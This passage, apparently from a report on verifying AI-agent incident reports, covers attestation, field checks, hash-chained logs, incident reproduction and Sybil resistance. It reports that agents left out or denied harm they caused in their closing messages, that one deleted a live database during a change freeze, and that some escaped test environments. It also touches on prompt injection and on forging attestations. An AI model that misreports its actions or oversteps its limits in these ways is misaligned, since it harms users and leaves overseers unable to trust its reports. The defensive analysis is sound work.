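An attestation is a signed statement about what software is running. The strongest kind comes from a processor with a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's own operating system cannot read or change. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes how such a statement can cover a particular input and output. For the deletion report, it could work like this:

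1. The registry sends A a fresh random value, so that A cannot reuse an old attestation.
2. A starts the agent and its model in the protected area, and the processor records a hash of the software, known as a measurement.
3. The agent reads the database log and writes the report. The processor signs the measurement together with a hash of the random value, the log and the report, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
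4. The registry checks the signature and the hashes, and looks up the measurement in a list of known software.

Large models usually run on graphics chips, which need their own attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that checks attestations from both kinds of chip. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the protection slows a small Llama model by under 7% and a larger one by almost nothing.

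If every check passes, the registry has good evidence that this software wrote this report after reading this log. None of the other methods can show as much from one report. If A handed over the log later, the registry could also confirm that it was the version the agent had read. But the attestation doesn't show that the log was accurate, and a prompt injection hidden in the log would not change the measurement.

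The measurement identifies the model only if it includes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If A's agent sends its questions to Claude over the internet, A's processor can measure only A's own software, and Anthropic would have to provide an attestation for the model. The registry also needs an up-to-date list of measurements. An unfamiliar measurement may just mean that A recently installed an update, so the registry should treat the model as unknown and not accuse A of lying.

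Attestations can also be forged. *πCreds* (2026) lists attacks on protected areas in AMD and Intel processors, including a practical way to extract the signing key by intercepting a computer's memory traffic. Someone with that key can sign a false statement about any software. The attack requires physical access to the computer, which A has if it owns the machine. Manufacturers do not promise to protect against attacks of this kind. An attestation from a machine in a cloud company's data centre is therefore more convincing, if the registry trusts the cloud company.

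A has to set all this up before the incident, because the processor cannot later measure software that ran without protection. A registry that required attestations would turn away most senders. It could instead accept attestations from operators that already produce them, and ask for one only when the model's identity would change how the registry handles the report.

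## Checking the report's fields and references

To find out whether B's agent really deleted anything, the registry can start with the report itself, because some false reports contradict themselves or name things that don't exist. Suppose the form has separate boxes and A's agent fills them in like this:

```
reporter:      firm A, key firm-a-reports-1
system:        supplier B's agent, version 4.2
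event type:    data deletion
event time:    2026-11-03T14:02:00Z
rows deleted:  412
rows before:   96,310
rows after:    95,898
source:        (address of a notice on B's website)
quotation:     "Our agent deleted 412 rows from a shared database."
description:   (free text)
```

The "Z" in the event time means UTC. A's agent added the source and the quotation a day later, after B had published the notice.

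The table lists seven checks, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Check | A version that fails | A false version that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields and types | "Rows deleted" contains the word "many" | The box contains 412, but nobody deleted anything |
| Allowed values | The event type is "sabotage", which is not on the list | The sender picks "data deletion" for an ordinary outage |
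| Possible times | A report that arrives at 14:10 UTC puts the deletion at 15:02 UTC | The sender invents a deletion at 14:02 |
| Agreement between fields | 95,988 rows remain, so 322 are missing and not 412 | The sender invents two totals that differ by 412 |
| Existence of whatever the report names | B has never released a version 4.2 | The sender copies the current version number from B's website |
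| Match between quotation and source | B's notice has "delayed" where the report has "deleted" | The notice reads "We found no evidence that our agent deleted 412 rows", and the sender quotes only the last five words |
| Duplicates | A's agent files the same report again after a dropped connection | The sender changes the time to 14:25 and the count to 398, and the registry records a second incident |

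The first four checks need only the report and its arrival time, and a computer can finish them in a fraction of a second. The registry should run these checks first and return all their errors together, so that an honest sender can fix them at once. It should also clean up the entries beforehand, so that it doesn't reject a report because a number field contains "412 rows".

### How many fields to require

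People who file reports generally want shorter forms than the people who receive them do. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. OpenAI's security form had 4 required fields, while the form of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had 18 to 20. Reporters said that too many required fields would discourage them. Developers wanted details that most forms lack, such as the exact version of a model and whether the reporter used it through a website or a programming interface.

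The team's own form, FLARE-AI, requires six fields: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and a time. Contact details are optional. The full form has up to 30 fields, but reporters see only those relevant to their earlier answers. The form produces a machine-readable file in JSON-LD, a format that labels every value and links the labels to published definitions, so a recipient's software can check the fields without interpreting prose. FLARE-AI was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations when Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced its release on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*.

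Agents change this trade-off, because a model can fill in 30 boxes almost as easily as six. Suppose each required field makes 3% of honest people give up. About 83% would finish a form with six fields, but only about 40% would finish one with 30. A forger's agent would finish both. A longer form therefore mainly deters honest people, unless the registry can check the extra answers.

Compulsory questions can also make an honest agent's report less accurate. Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* that a language model tends to fill gaps in its information with something plausible. If A's agent cannot see how many rows remain but has to enter a number, it may invent one. Longpre and colleagues added an "unknown" option for the affected model because the form would otherwise force incorrect selections. The deletion registry could accept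 "unknown" for every question except what happened, which system was involved and roughly when it happened.

Requiring strong evidence would also exclude many genuine reports. *Ulysses* (2026) estimates, from a sample of published security advisories, that roughly half lacked proof that the flaw could be exploited. An optional evidence field would let the registry read well-supported reports sooner without rejecting the others.

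A long description is a poor substitute for evidence. In *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of bug reports to open-source projects, reports involving AI had a median length of 2,573 characters, compared with 1,636 for the rest. Ding and colleagues point out that clear, well-organised writing used to be a useful sign of careful work, but anyone can now produce it.

Longpre and colleagues do not treat spam or deliberately false reports as a separate problem. The closest they come is a warning from security researchers that near-identical reports could flood the system, which led to a suggestion that software compare reports by meaning rather than exact wording. They also acknowledge that anonymity makes claims harder to verify and that weak access controls could let people abuse the distribution of reports, but none of this provides a way to test whether a report is true.

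That gap will matter more once distribution works fully, because one false report could then waste time at dozens of organisations. FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports, so each recipient has to find duplicates on its own. Every report has an identifier that helps recipients recognise a second copy, but a forger who fills in the form again would presumably get a new identifier.

### Impossible times and conflicting totals

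A time check compares the event time with the registry's own record of when the report arrived. Suppose A's agent runs in Paris and enters the local time of the deletion, 15:02, as if it were UTC. The report reaches the registry 52 minutes before the supposed event, so it fails the check. The same mistake in New York produces 09:02, which is before the report arrived, so the report passes. B would then search the wrong hour of its logs, find nothing and conclude that the report was false.

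The check therefore catches this mistake only where local time is ahead of UTC. To prevent it elsewhere, the form could ask for the local time and time zone separately and convert the time to UTC itself. Time zones are easy to overlook, and the sample report from Longpre and colleagues has a creation time without one.

Limiting how old an incident may be is riskier. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip in Philadelphia, so a registry that accepted only incidents from the past month would have rejected Anthropic's account of it. A better test is whether the events could have happened in the order given. If B released version 4.2 on 10 November, that version cannot have deleted anything on 3 November.

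When two fields disagree, the cause is often innocent. In the table's failing version, someone swapped two digits and typed 95,988 instead of 95,898. Other changes to a live database can also cause a mismatch. If customers added five rows between the two counts, the total would fall by only 407 even though B's agent deleted 412. The registry should ask A what caused the mismatch before rejecting the report.

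The FLARE-AI sample report shows how strictly requiring the system field to match the description could go wrong. The field names GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the description gives results for two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. This rule would reject the report, although the same flaw could affect all three models.

### The curl report and its missing function

On 4 May 2025 the curl project received a report that would have passed most checks on its form. In *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, evilginx (2025) claimed that a malicious server could corrupt the memory of curl 8.13.0 by sending two streams of data that each depended on the other. The report included attack code, setup instructions and a patch for the server software. It also included output from GDB, a program for examining other programs as they run, showing a crash in the function `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`.

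*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) summarises a talk in which Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, described a report that cited a nonexistent function and included a faked GDB session. Stenberg admitted he had spent far too much time on it. The report's patch also did not work with current versions of the server software. *Open source project curl is sick of users submitting “AI slop” vulnerabilities* (Purdy, 2025) says that when curl's developers asked about the patch, the sender explained what a cyclic dependency is and never supplied a new patch. The project closed the report as not applicable.

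An existence check would have caught this report. A program could have searched the source code of curl 8.13.0, and of the libraries it uses, for the function's name and found nothing within seconds. The same search discredits the GDB session, since a program cannot crash inside a function it doesn't contain. The search has to include the libraries because a real function from ngtcp2, a separate library that curl can use, might not appear in curl's own code.

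Two other clues would have taken less work to check. The patch's header gave a count of nine added lines, but only five followed, so comparing the two counts would have revealed the mismatch. The crash appeared under the heading "Expected Output", which would be an odd label for something the sender had seen.

For the deletion report, the registry can look up B's product and its version history, but not the name of a table inside A's private database. It should therefore distinguish names it searched for and did not find from names it could not check. A name it did not find may be a typo or an old name for a real product, so the registry should give the sender a chance to correct it.

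Software should do these searches because people often skip them. GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-written text and false citations, scanned 300 papers under review for ICLR, an AI conference, and found that 50 cited at least one source that appeared to be invented. Three to five experts had already reviewed each of those papers, and most had missed the problem. This is a vendor's own count, and the papers were not incident reports, but a hurried incident reviewer could easily make the same mistake. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that invented locations in source code can also be hard to recognise without checking the code.

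A false report can refer only to real things. *Copilot or Culprit?* describes an AI-written report about Browser-use, a tool that lets agents operate a web browser. The report warned that an attacker could misuse a setting named `TEMPLATE_REPO_URL`. The name was real but referred to a fixed value in the program that an attacker could not control. bagder's *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, a list that Stenberg publishes under that username, has 36 entries, five of which blame `strcpy` in their titles. `strcpy` is a standard function for copying text, so a search for its name would not have flagged those reports.

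### A source and an exact quotation

The Agent Incident Registry, a catalogue of publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, also requires evidence that a source supports the report. Its form, *Submit an incident*, asks for a link, a description of up to 2,000 characters and a contact address. The curators then retrieve the source and copy a sentence that confirms the event. If they cannot verify a submission this way, they quarantine it and promise that it is "not quietly dropped".

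*The Agent Incident Registry* reports 487 records as of September 2026. The curators searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and news reports, and collected 602 candidates, of which 115 were duplicates that they merged. Each record has at least one page that they retrieved and a word-for-word quotation from it. They quarantined another 52 leads for which they could retrieve no source, and left them out of the statistics.

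The curators do not claim to have independently proved or reproduced the events. They state that a quotation shows only that a source made a claim, not that every detail of it is correct. They rated 457 records as high confidence and 30, which relied on secondary reports, as medium confidence. A second person reviewed all 487 records but could see the first person's decisions and may have been influenced by them.

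An exact quotation can support a false record. Wang and colleagues found a headline saying that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show. A curator who quoted it would have satisfied a rule that required only a source and a matching sentence. They caught the mistake by reading the broadcaster's own investigation, which blamed human error.

For the deletion report, the registry could check the quotation as follows:

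1. It retrieves the notice and saves a copy with the date and time.
2. It evens out spacing and quotation marks, then searches the notice for the exact words in the report.
3. A person reads the surrounding paragraph to see whether it supports the claim. This catches a quotation that leaves out "We found no evidence that".
4. The person records who published the notice and how they knew what had happened.

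B's notice is unusually good evidence because B has little reason to admit to a deletion that never happened. But before B published it, A's report had no public source, and the Agent Incident Registry's rule would have quarantined the report. The rule works well for a catalogue of events that are already public. A channel for first-hand reports needs another way to accept them, because this rule would hold back accurate reports from witnesses and admit errors that a newspaper has printed.

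Firms accused in a registry also need a way to correct it. The Agent Incident Registry's curators work for a company that sells security products for agents, and they disclose this as a conflict of interest. They planned a correction process independent of their employer, but it was not yet running in September.

### Finding duplicates

Duplicates made up 19% of the Agent Incident Registry's candidates. To find them, the curators looked for pairs with the same identifier, source or quotation, the same company and date, or similar titles. They also used codenames as a clue. A person then reviewed each proposed match.

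First-hand reports are harder to match because they share no published source. A might report 412 deleted rows at 14:02, while B reports "about 400" at 14:04 by its own clock. The registry could propose a match whenever two reports name the same firms and give times less than ten minutes apart. But if B's clean-up job ran every five minutes and deleted rows twice, merging the reports would hide an incident. The registry should keep both originals and a record of the merger so it can separate them later.

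The number of comparisons rises quickly as reports accumulate. Comparing every pair among 10,000 reports takes almost 50 million comparisons. If the registry compares only reports that name the same supplier, and there are 100 suppliers with 100 reports each, it needs 495,000. But a report that misspells B's name will end up in the wrong group.

A search for duplicates will miss a repeated report if there is no earlier record to match. Ding and colleagues warn that a model can present a flaw as a new discovery when developers fixed it years ago without announcing it. An incident registry would have the same problem if A and B had settled a deletion privately in 2025 and someone later filed it with a new date.

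### False reports that pass every check

Language models are good at producing details that agree with each other. A forger can ask one for a deletion report in which the totals match, the version is current and the event took place during B's working hours. The model can also run the registry's published checks on its draft and fix any errors before submitting it.

*AnyPoC* (2026) shows how readily agents supply evidence for a false claim. The researchers gave coding agents a mix of true and false bug reports and asked for a small program demonstrating each bug. Two ordinary agents failed to reject 96% and 85% of the false reports, and tended to write plausible programs that demonstrated nothing. An agent that has to attach evidence to an incident report might behave similarly, although incidents differ from software bugs.

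The curl report from May 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to what a registry will receive now. A year later, curl was getting security reports at four to five times the 2024 rate, and their quality was far higher, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). A search for invented names is still worth running because it takes little effort, but it will probably catch a smaller share of false reports as models improve.

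A sender can also publish the page it cites. A forger could frame B by posting a confession on a copy of B's website, and the report's quotation would match the page. The registry should rely only on a web address for B that it has confirmed independently, as at enrolment.

The registry can accept pages that the reporter wrote as a clear statement of what the reporter claims, but should not treat them as corroboration. It should not refuse them all, because many researchers publish their own findings. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, a single independent research site was the first source for 75 of the 336 records in the main analysis. The registry also has to watch for circular sources. If a news site repeats the registry's own unverified entry about B, A might later cite the article as confirmation.

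### Opening submitted links

To check a source, the registry has to open a link that a stranger chose. The precautions for downloading keys also apply here, including blocks on internal addresses and limits on file size. The registry has to repeat them at every redirect, because a harmless address can forward to a forbidden one. It should open links on an isolated computer that holds no passwords, and reset that computer afterwards, because the page or an attached file may contain malicious code.

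Some links trigger an action as soon as anyone opens them. A link from an email might approve a payment or confirm an account without asking for a password, and the request would appear to come from the registry. Software should therefore not open links that seem to contain a one-time code until a person has looked at them.

Opening a link can also expose a source. Suppose the engineer at B who reported the deletion under a pseudonymous key cites a page on B's internal website. If the registry tries to open it, B's server may record a visit from the registry's network, and B can work out which employees knew the address. The registry should ask the engineer for a copy of the page instead of opening the link.

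The owner of a page can show the registry one version and everyone else another, or change the text after the registry has approved the report. Opening the page from an unrelated network can reveal whether the registry was shown a different version, and saving a copy protects against later changes. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend making incident reports tamper-evident, which would be sensible for saved sources too. The registry can store a hash of each copy with an outside service on the day it retrieves the page. If B later deletes its notice and denies having published it, the hash shows that the registry has not altered its copy since that day.

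## Checking the report against logs, reproductions and other reports

A forger can invent a deletion report that passes every check on its fields, but planting matching entries in other companies' records would be much harder. The registry should therefore start with the logs when it checks whether B's agent deleted 412 rows at 14:02.

### Which logs to ask for

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what firms should put in an incident report and what they should keep in case an investigator asks for it. The report should give the exact version of the model and the agent software, and describe the tools the agent could use. The firm should keep the full activity log, a timestamped record of everything that went into and came out of the agent, including its instructions, the pages and tool results it read, its written reasoning and its actions. This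 log can contain personal data, so only a redacted version belongs in the report. Firms should also record the state of a tool before, during and after the agent used it. For firm A's database, that would include the number of rows.

Four sets of records could help settle the deletion.

| Record | Who holds it | What it could show | Why it might not be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database log | The company that hosts the database | Which account sent the delete command, when, and how many rows it removed | A and B may share an account, or A may never have switched on this kind of logging |
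| Backups from before and after 14:02 | The database host | Which rows disappeared | They don't show who deleted the rows |
| Activity log of B's agent | B | The command the agent sent and the instruction that led to it | B could edit or withhold it |
| Activity log of A's agent | A | What the agent read before it reported a deletion | A could edit it, and it covers only A's side |

The host's log is probably the best evidence, because the host has no stake in the dispute. But A is the host's customer, so the registry should first check whether A's administrators can edit that log. If the two firms share a database account, the registry also needs B's log to determine whose agent sent the command. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that clocks in connected systems often disagree, so the registry should match the two logs by transaction number where it can.

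A narrow request is easier for B to accept. The registry could ask for every command that B's agent sent to this database between 13:55 and 14:10, with customers' details removed. It should ask quickly, because logs get deleted. Ezell and colleagues found that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements with some customers to store nothing. If B took 72 days to notice a deletion in the database, as Anthropic did with the false tip in Philadelphia, logs kept for 30 days would be gone. On the day the report arrives, the registry should ask A and B to preserve their logs, even if the report is still in quarantine.

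The EU's AI Act will require operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but not before December 2027. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the law does not specify whether logs must include tool calls, changes to the agent's memory or task handoffs between agents. They also warn that six months may be too short when an attacker compromises an agent gradually.

B may refuse. Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have little incentive to share some of what they learn from incidents, and an incident registry usually can't force them to. A refusal is weak evidence against B, because an innocent firm might also refuse to protect its customers' data. The registry can note that B declined and leave the report unverified.

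### How a hash chain reveals edits

A log is much more convincing if its owner cannot quietly change it later. A hash chain makes changes detectable by calculating each entry's hash from both the entry and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is the i-th entry, H is the hash function, ‖ means joining two pieces of text, and h_0 is an agreed starting value. B's log might look like this, with made-up hashes shortened to four characters:

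```
i    entry                                   h_i
1    14:01:58  clean-up job starts           7c1e
2    14:02:00  agent deletes 412 rows        a93f
3    14:02:01  clean-up job ends             05d2
```

If B changes 412 to 12, the hash a93f no longer matches the second entry. B can calculate a new hash, but then 05d2 no longer matches the third entry, because it came from a93f. B can recalculate that one too, which gives a consistent chain that ends in a different hash, say e8b0. Only someone who already holds 05d2 can tell that B has rewritten the log.

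B therefore has to send its latest hash to an outsider, such as the registry, at regular intervals. The outsider cannot read the log from the hash. If B sends one every five minutes, it has at most five minutes to alter or remove an entry without leaving a trace.

To check the chain, the registry needs every entry between two of the hashes it holds, and most of those entries may concern other customers. B can keep those entries private by hashing each entry separately and building the chain from those hashes. It can then hand over the deletion entry in full and only the hashes of the others. B should add a random value to each entry before hashing it, because otherwise somebody could work out a short entry by hashing likely guesses.

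A hash chain does not protect against an entry that was false from the start. If B's agent deletes 412 rows but logs only 12 deletions, the chain preserves the wrong number. It also can't reveal an action that nobody logged, so the database or another program that the agent cannot control should write the log.

### Evidence from a compromised agent

*Beyond Predictable Paths* gives several reasons to collect evidence while an agent is running. The text that hijacks an agent may be in its working context only briefly and leave no trace, so Pustozerova and colleagues recommend saving the full context in a form that nobody can alter. They also recommend recording every change to the agent's memory, since an attacker may plant an instruction long before it takes effect. For each tool call, they would record whose identity and permissions the agent used, which could show, for example, that B's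 agent deleted the rows while logged in as one of A's employees.

These recommendations are expert judgement, and the experts did not test them. The experts consider the completeness and reliability of incident reports an open problem, and say that researchers have barely studied how an agent might defeat a forensic investigation.

Agents can give poor accounts of what they did even when nobody has hijacked them. Wang and colleagues compared agents' closing messages to users with what had happened in simulated incidents, many of which involved no attacker. Agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions (57%), and those running on GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49 (37%). An agent might do better if somebody asked it directly about a deletion, but the registry still should not give much weight to a denial from B's agent. An agent's written reasoning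 is more informative, though Ezell and colleagues caution that it doesn't always match how the model reached its decision.

### Rebuilding an incident

If the logs are missing, the registry could try to reproduce the incident. Wang and colleagues built ROGUE-AI, a system that does this for published incidents. It builds two offline copies of the situation, one with the hazard reported as the cause and one without it, and runs agents in both. A program then checks the files and databases to determine whether any harm occurred.

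In one of the incidents, in July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. According to the report, the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. In the rebuilt version, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search function. If the agent runs the project's tests to check its fix, the tests wipe 1,206 live records. The control version is the same except that the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions.

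For a given model, the hazard's effect is the difference between the two rates of harm:

τ = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

In this formula, h is the harm, H is the hazard, and "do" means that the experimenter added or removed the hazard. Suppose the registry reproduced the deletion at A, and B's agent deleted the wrong rows in 9 of 15 sessions with the hazard and in none of 15 without it. The estimate of τ would be 0.6. If the hazard made no difference, all nine harmful sessions would be among the 15 with the hazard in only about one in 2,900 experiments.

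ROGUE-AI produced 108 replications of 96 incidents. Five current models ran each version three times. They caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it. The combined results supported the reported cause at a statistically significant level in 32 replications. Another 23 produced some harm but too little to be significant, 51 produced none, and 2 had no usable control.

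Wang and colleagues then investigated the 51 failures. Older or weaker models reproduced 23 of them without any changes, which suggests that newer models have stopped making those mistakes. Another 16 were reproduced after changes such as giving the agent more turns or adding a product detail that the report had left out. This brought the total reproduced to 96 of 108, or 89%. That figure is generous because a single harmful session counted as a replication.

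The remaining 12 reproductions never worked. In seven, an agent had destroyed data or cloud systems, and the reports included the harmful command but little of the conversation and tool output before it. Three were escapes from test environments, and each escape required a step the agent had no apparent reason to take. The last two were prompt injections, which Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised and refused to follow.

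One of these two was EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Researchers demonstrated the flaw and reported it to Microsoft, which then fixed it. A registry that accepted only incidents it could reproduce might well have rejected that report.

### What a reproduction proves

A successful reproduction shows that the reported cause can lead to the reported harm, but not that it did so at firm A on 3 November. A forger could choose a common failure, such as an agent mistaking a live table for a test one, and the invented incident might reproduce as easily as a real one. ROGUE-AI provides no estimate of how often invented incidents would reproduce, because Wang and colleagues replicated only incidents that they had already verified.

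A working demonstration proves that a reported software flaw exists. But an incident report is about a past event, so a demonstration today can only make the report more plausible.

A failed reproduction proves even less. Suppose B's clean-up job runs every five minutes and deletes the wrong rows once in 1,000 runs. A would lose data about every three and a half days, but 30 test runs would have a 97% chance of showing nothing wrong. The result can also depend on who builds the test. When a second model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the originals, the two versions agreed in only 6 cases on whether the incident recurred.

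Reproduction is more useful once the host's log has confirmed the deletion but the firms disagree about the cause. A might say that B's agent confused two tables, while B blames a clean-up rule that A wrote. The registry could reproduce both scenarios with invented data if the firms supply the agent's version, its instructions and what it read just before the deletion. This need not be expensive, since ROGUE-AI's replications cost an average of $3.28 each to build.

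### When several reporters agree

Other reports of the same deletion can make an incident report more believable, but they add less support if such reports are often filed when nothing was deleted.

Suppose an agent with access to the database would report a real deletion 50% of the time and an imaginary one 10% of the time. A report is then five times as likely if the deletion happened, so each independent report multiplies the odds by five. The odds are the chance that the deletion happened divided by the chance that it didn't. If the registry starts from a 5% chance, the odds are 1 to 19, and the first report raises them to 5 to 19.

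| Independent reports | Odds that the deletion happened | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 5 to 19 | 21% |
| 2 | 25 to 19 | 57% |
| 3 | 125 to 19 | 87% |
| 4 | 625 to 19 | 97% |

Three reports would justify a private alert to B but would fall short of the 95% that the earlier example required for a public accusation. If one sender filed all three under different names (a simple Sybil attack), the registry would have only one witness, and the chance would be 21%, not the 87% it would get by counting names.

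Reports from honest, unconnected firms can also depend on each other. If someone publishes a fake notice of the deletion, three firms' agents might read it and each file a report with a valid signature. Even a small risk of this removes most of the value of agreement. When no deletion has happened, three agents that make mistakes independently would all report one 0.1% of the time. If a fake notice also convinces all three in 2% of those cases, the chance of three false reports rises to about 2.1%. Together the reports then multiply the odds that the deletion happened by only about 6 instead of 125. The registry should put the chance that it happened at 24%, hardly more than for a single report.

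Agents that run on the same model may also misread a confusing log in the same way. Using different models may not help much, judging by ROGUE-AI, which tested five models from four companies. All five caused harm in 18 of the 108 replications and none did in 51, so they differed in only 39. Differences between situations explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained 2%. These experiments measured agents' own mistakes, not their reports of other agents' mistakes, so they are only indirect evidence about witnesses.

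The registry should ask each reporter how it learned of the deletion, what it had read and which model it used. If several reports rely on the same page or log, it is safer to count them as one. A database log and a backup together are better evidence than three models' readings of the same log. Reports that share an error probably have a common source, for example if the host's log shows 412 deleted rows and three reports all give 421.

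An agent's failure to report an incident is also evidence about whether it happened. Suppose agents from six firms could see the table, and only three reported the deletion. An agent stays silent 50% of the time after a real deletion and 90% of the time otherwise, so each silent agent multiplies the odds of a real deletion by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The three silent agents together lower the chance that the deletion happened from 87% to 53%. The registry can make this adjustment only if it knows which agents had access and were running at the time.

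### How cars report each other

Car makers and standards bodies have designed a system in which machines report other machines. Cars and roadside equipment can broadcast signed radio messages giving their position and speed. *VeReMi*, a dataset for testing the detection of false messages, points out that a signature does not guarantee that the message is correct. A car with a broken sensor or a malicious owner can sign a false position with a valid key.

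The European standards body for telecommunications specifies how to report such messages in ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026). The process works like this:

1. A car compares an incoming message with physical limits, earlier messages from the same sender, its map, its own sensors and messages from other vehicles.
2. If something doesn't fit, the car can write a report that names the failed checks and includes the original signed messages.
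3. The car signs the report with a short-term certificate that does not reveal its long-term identity. It encrypts the report for a central body, the Misbehaviour Authority, and sends it when it has a connection.
4. The authority verifies the evidence, considers it together with other information and decides what to do.

The evidence is strong because the accused car signed it. Suppose a car signs two messages, one second apart, with positions 500 metres apart. The authority can calculate a speed of 1,800 kilometres an hour, and the reporting car could not have forged either message. But if the reporting car says its camera showed an empty road where the accused car's message described an obstacle, the authority has to rely partly on a camera reading that the reporter supplied.

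Firms A and B could do the same if B's agent signed every command it sent to the database. A could then attach the signed delete command to its report, and B could deny sending it only by claiming that someone had stolen the key or hijacked the agent. The registry would still need the host's log to confirm that the command ran and removed 412 rows. The firms would also have to set up signing before anything went wrong.

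Some false claims are hard to check even in this system. *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* (2021) examines messages in which cars share what their sensors detect. An attacker whose sensors reach 100 metres could claim a range of 200 metres and report an imaginary object 190 metres away. No single receiver could disprove the claim. Someone could also blind an uncompromised car's sensors from a distance, causing it to send false information. A hijacked agent creates much the same problem for the registry.

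The central authority is expected to handle some wrong reports. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Misbehaviour Detection and Reporting* (2021), a car industry white paper, describes a French project in which the authority repeats the reporter's checks on the attached evidence. It then uses all the reports about a car to classify it as genuine, faulty or malicious. A faulty car would be suspended while its maker investigated, and a malicious one would be unable to get new certificates. The incident registry could similarly distinguish an agent with a bug from one whose operator meant to cause damage. At the time, the consortium had mostly simulations to go on and said that field tests had not yet produced enough results.

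Protecting drivers' privacy makes it harder to count witnesses. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018) describes the American design, in which an intermediary mixes reports from several cars so that the authority cannot follow one reporter's route. The short-term certificates that ETSI requires also make counting harder, because one car that reported under three of them could look like three witnesses unless another part of the system limited this.

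A car's message is also easier to check than an agent's account, because position and speed are numbers with physical limits, whereas a database can lose 412 rows for many ordinary reasons. Even for cars, agreeing on what happened doesn't determine how to respond. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024), from an industry association for connected vehicles, notes that there were no standards for deciding which penalty or repair fits which kind of misbehaviour.

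## Limiting floods and false identities

Agreement between reporters is weak evidence if one sender can pose as all of them, and nobody can check logs carefully when ten thousand reports arrive in a week. A cap on reports per sender can help with both problems only if new identities are hard to create. Otherwise, a sender who reaches the cap can continue under another name.

### Why a cap fails when identities are free

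In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) proved that nobody can rule out such attacks without a central authority, unless all participants have nearly the same resources and take the same tests at the same time.

The registry never sees the firm or person behind a report, only an identity such as a key. A key is hard to forge and stays the same from one message to the next, but a computer can generate thousands of them. Without a trusted agency, the registry has two ways to find out whether two keys belong to different parties. It can test the key holders itself, or it can let reporters it already accepts vouch for new ones.

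A direct test of whether senders are separate parties has to set a task that one party could not do twice at once, such as answering within a short time, storing a large file or solving a computational puzzle. The registry also has to make the test easy enough for its weakest honest sender to pass, so an attacker with 50 times that sender's computing power can pass as 50 senders.

Even that limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same moment. If the registry tests new senders one at a time, an attacker can solve a puzzle, register a key and repeat the process on the same computer. An incident registry can't test everyone together, because its senders arrive when incidents happen. Requiring each sender to store a large file would partly solve this, because the registry could keep asking for excerpts and drop any key whose holder can't produce them. But the file would have to fill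 most of the sender's disk, and few firms would accept that just to be able to report incidents.

If the registry accepts anyone for whom three existing reporters vouch, an attacker who controls three accounts can vouch for any number of new ones. Sharing the testing of newcomers among registries doesn't prevent false identities either. Suppose 12 registries test newcomers at different times, and each accepts any name that three of them have tested. An attacker with only enough computing power for one identity can give a different name to each of four groups of three registries, one group after another, and get all four names accepted.

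Douceur concludes that large systems need an authority to tie identities to parties, and points out that some already rely on one implicitly. His example is a storage system that identified computers by their network addresses. A privacy feature proposed for the internet's newer addressing system would have undermined that method. A registry that treats each phone number as a separate person similarly depends on phone companies, and cheap virtual numbers could defeat its check. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, which classified 90 papers, found that resource tests were the most common proposal, even though Douceur had shown that they cannot prevent the attack in practice.

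The proof concerns computer networks with no central authority. An incident registry can act as that authority, for instance by checking applicants against a company register when they enrol. Caps can therefore work, but they are only as reliable as the enrolment check.

### What a flood costs the attacker

Suppose an attacker wants to submit R reports. Writing each one costs g, the registry charges a fee of d per report, each identity may file q reports, and a new identity costs e. The total is:

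cost = R(g + d) + (R/q)e

The number of identities is R/q, rounded up to a whole number. For a large flood, the cost per report is g + d + e/q, so the cap affects only the last term. If e is zero, even the strictest cap adds nothing to the attacker's cost.

If a registry enrols anyone with an email address, charges nothing and allows five reports per account, an attacker needs 2,000 accounts to file 10,000 reports. Assuming a language model can write a forged report for two cents and a new email account costs one cent, the attacker pays $200 for the reports and $20 for the accounts, or $220 in all. Cutting the cap to one report per account would raise the total to only $300, and every honest firm with two incidents would have to ask for an exception.

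Now suppose the registry also requires a registered domain and a phone line that its staff can call, which together cost $50 per identity. The writing still costs $200, but 2,000 identities cost $100,000, for a total of $100,200. With a cap of one, the total would be $500,200. An honest firm pays the $50 once. All these prices are illustrative.

A ban has much the same effect as a strict cap. If the registry catches an account's first forgery and bans the account before it files a second, the attacker gets only one report from each identity, whatever the official limit. This is expensive for the attacker if identities cost $50 each, but it hardly matters if they cost a cent.

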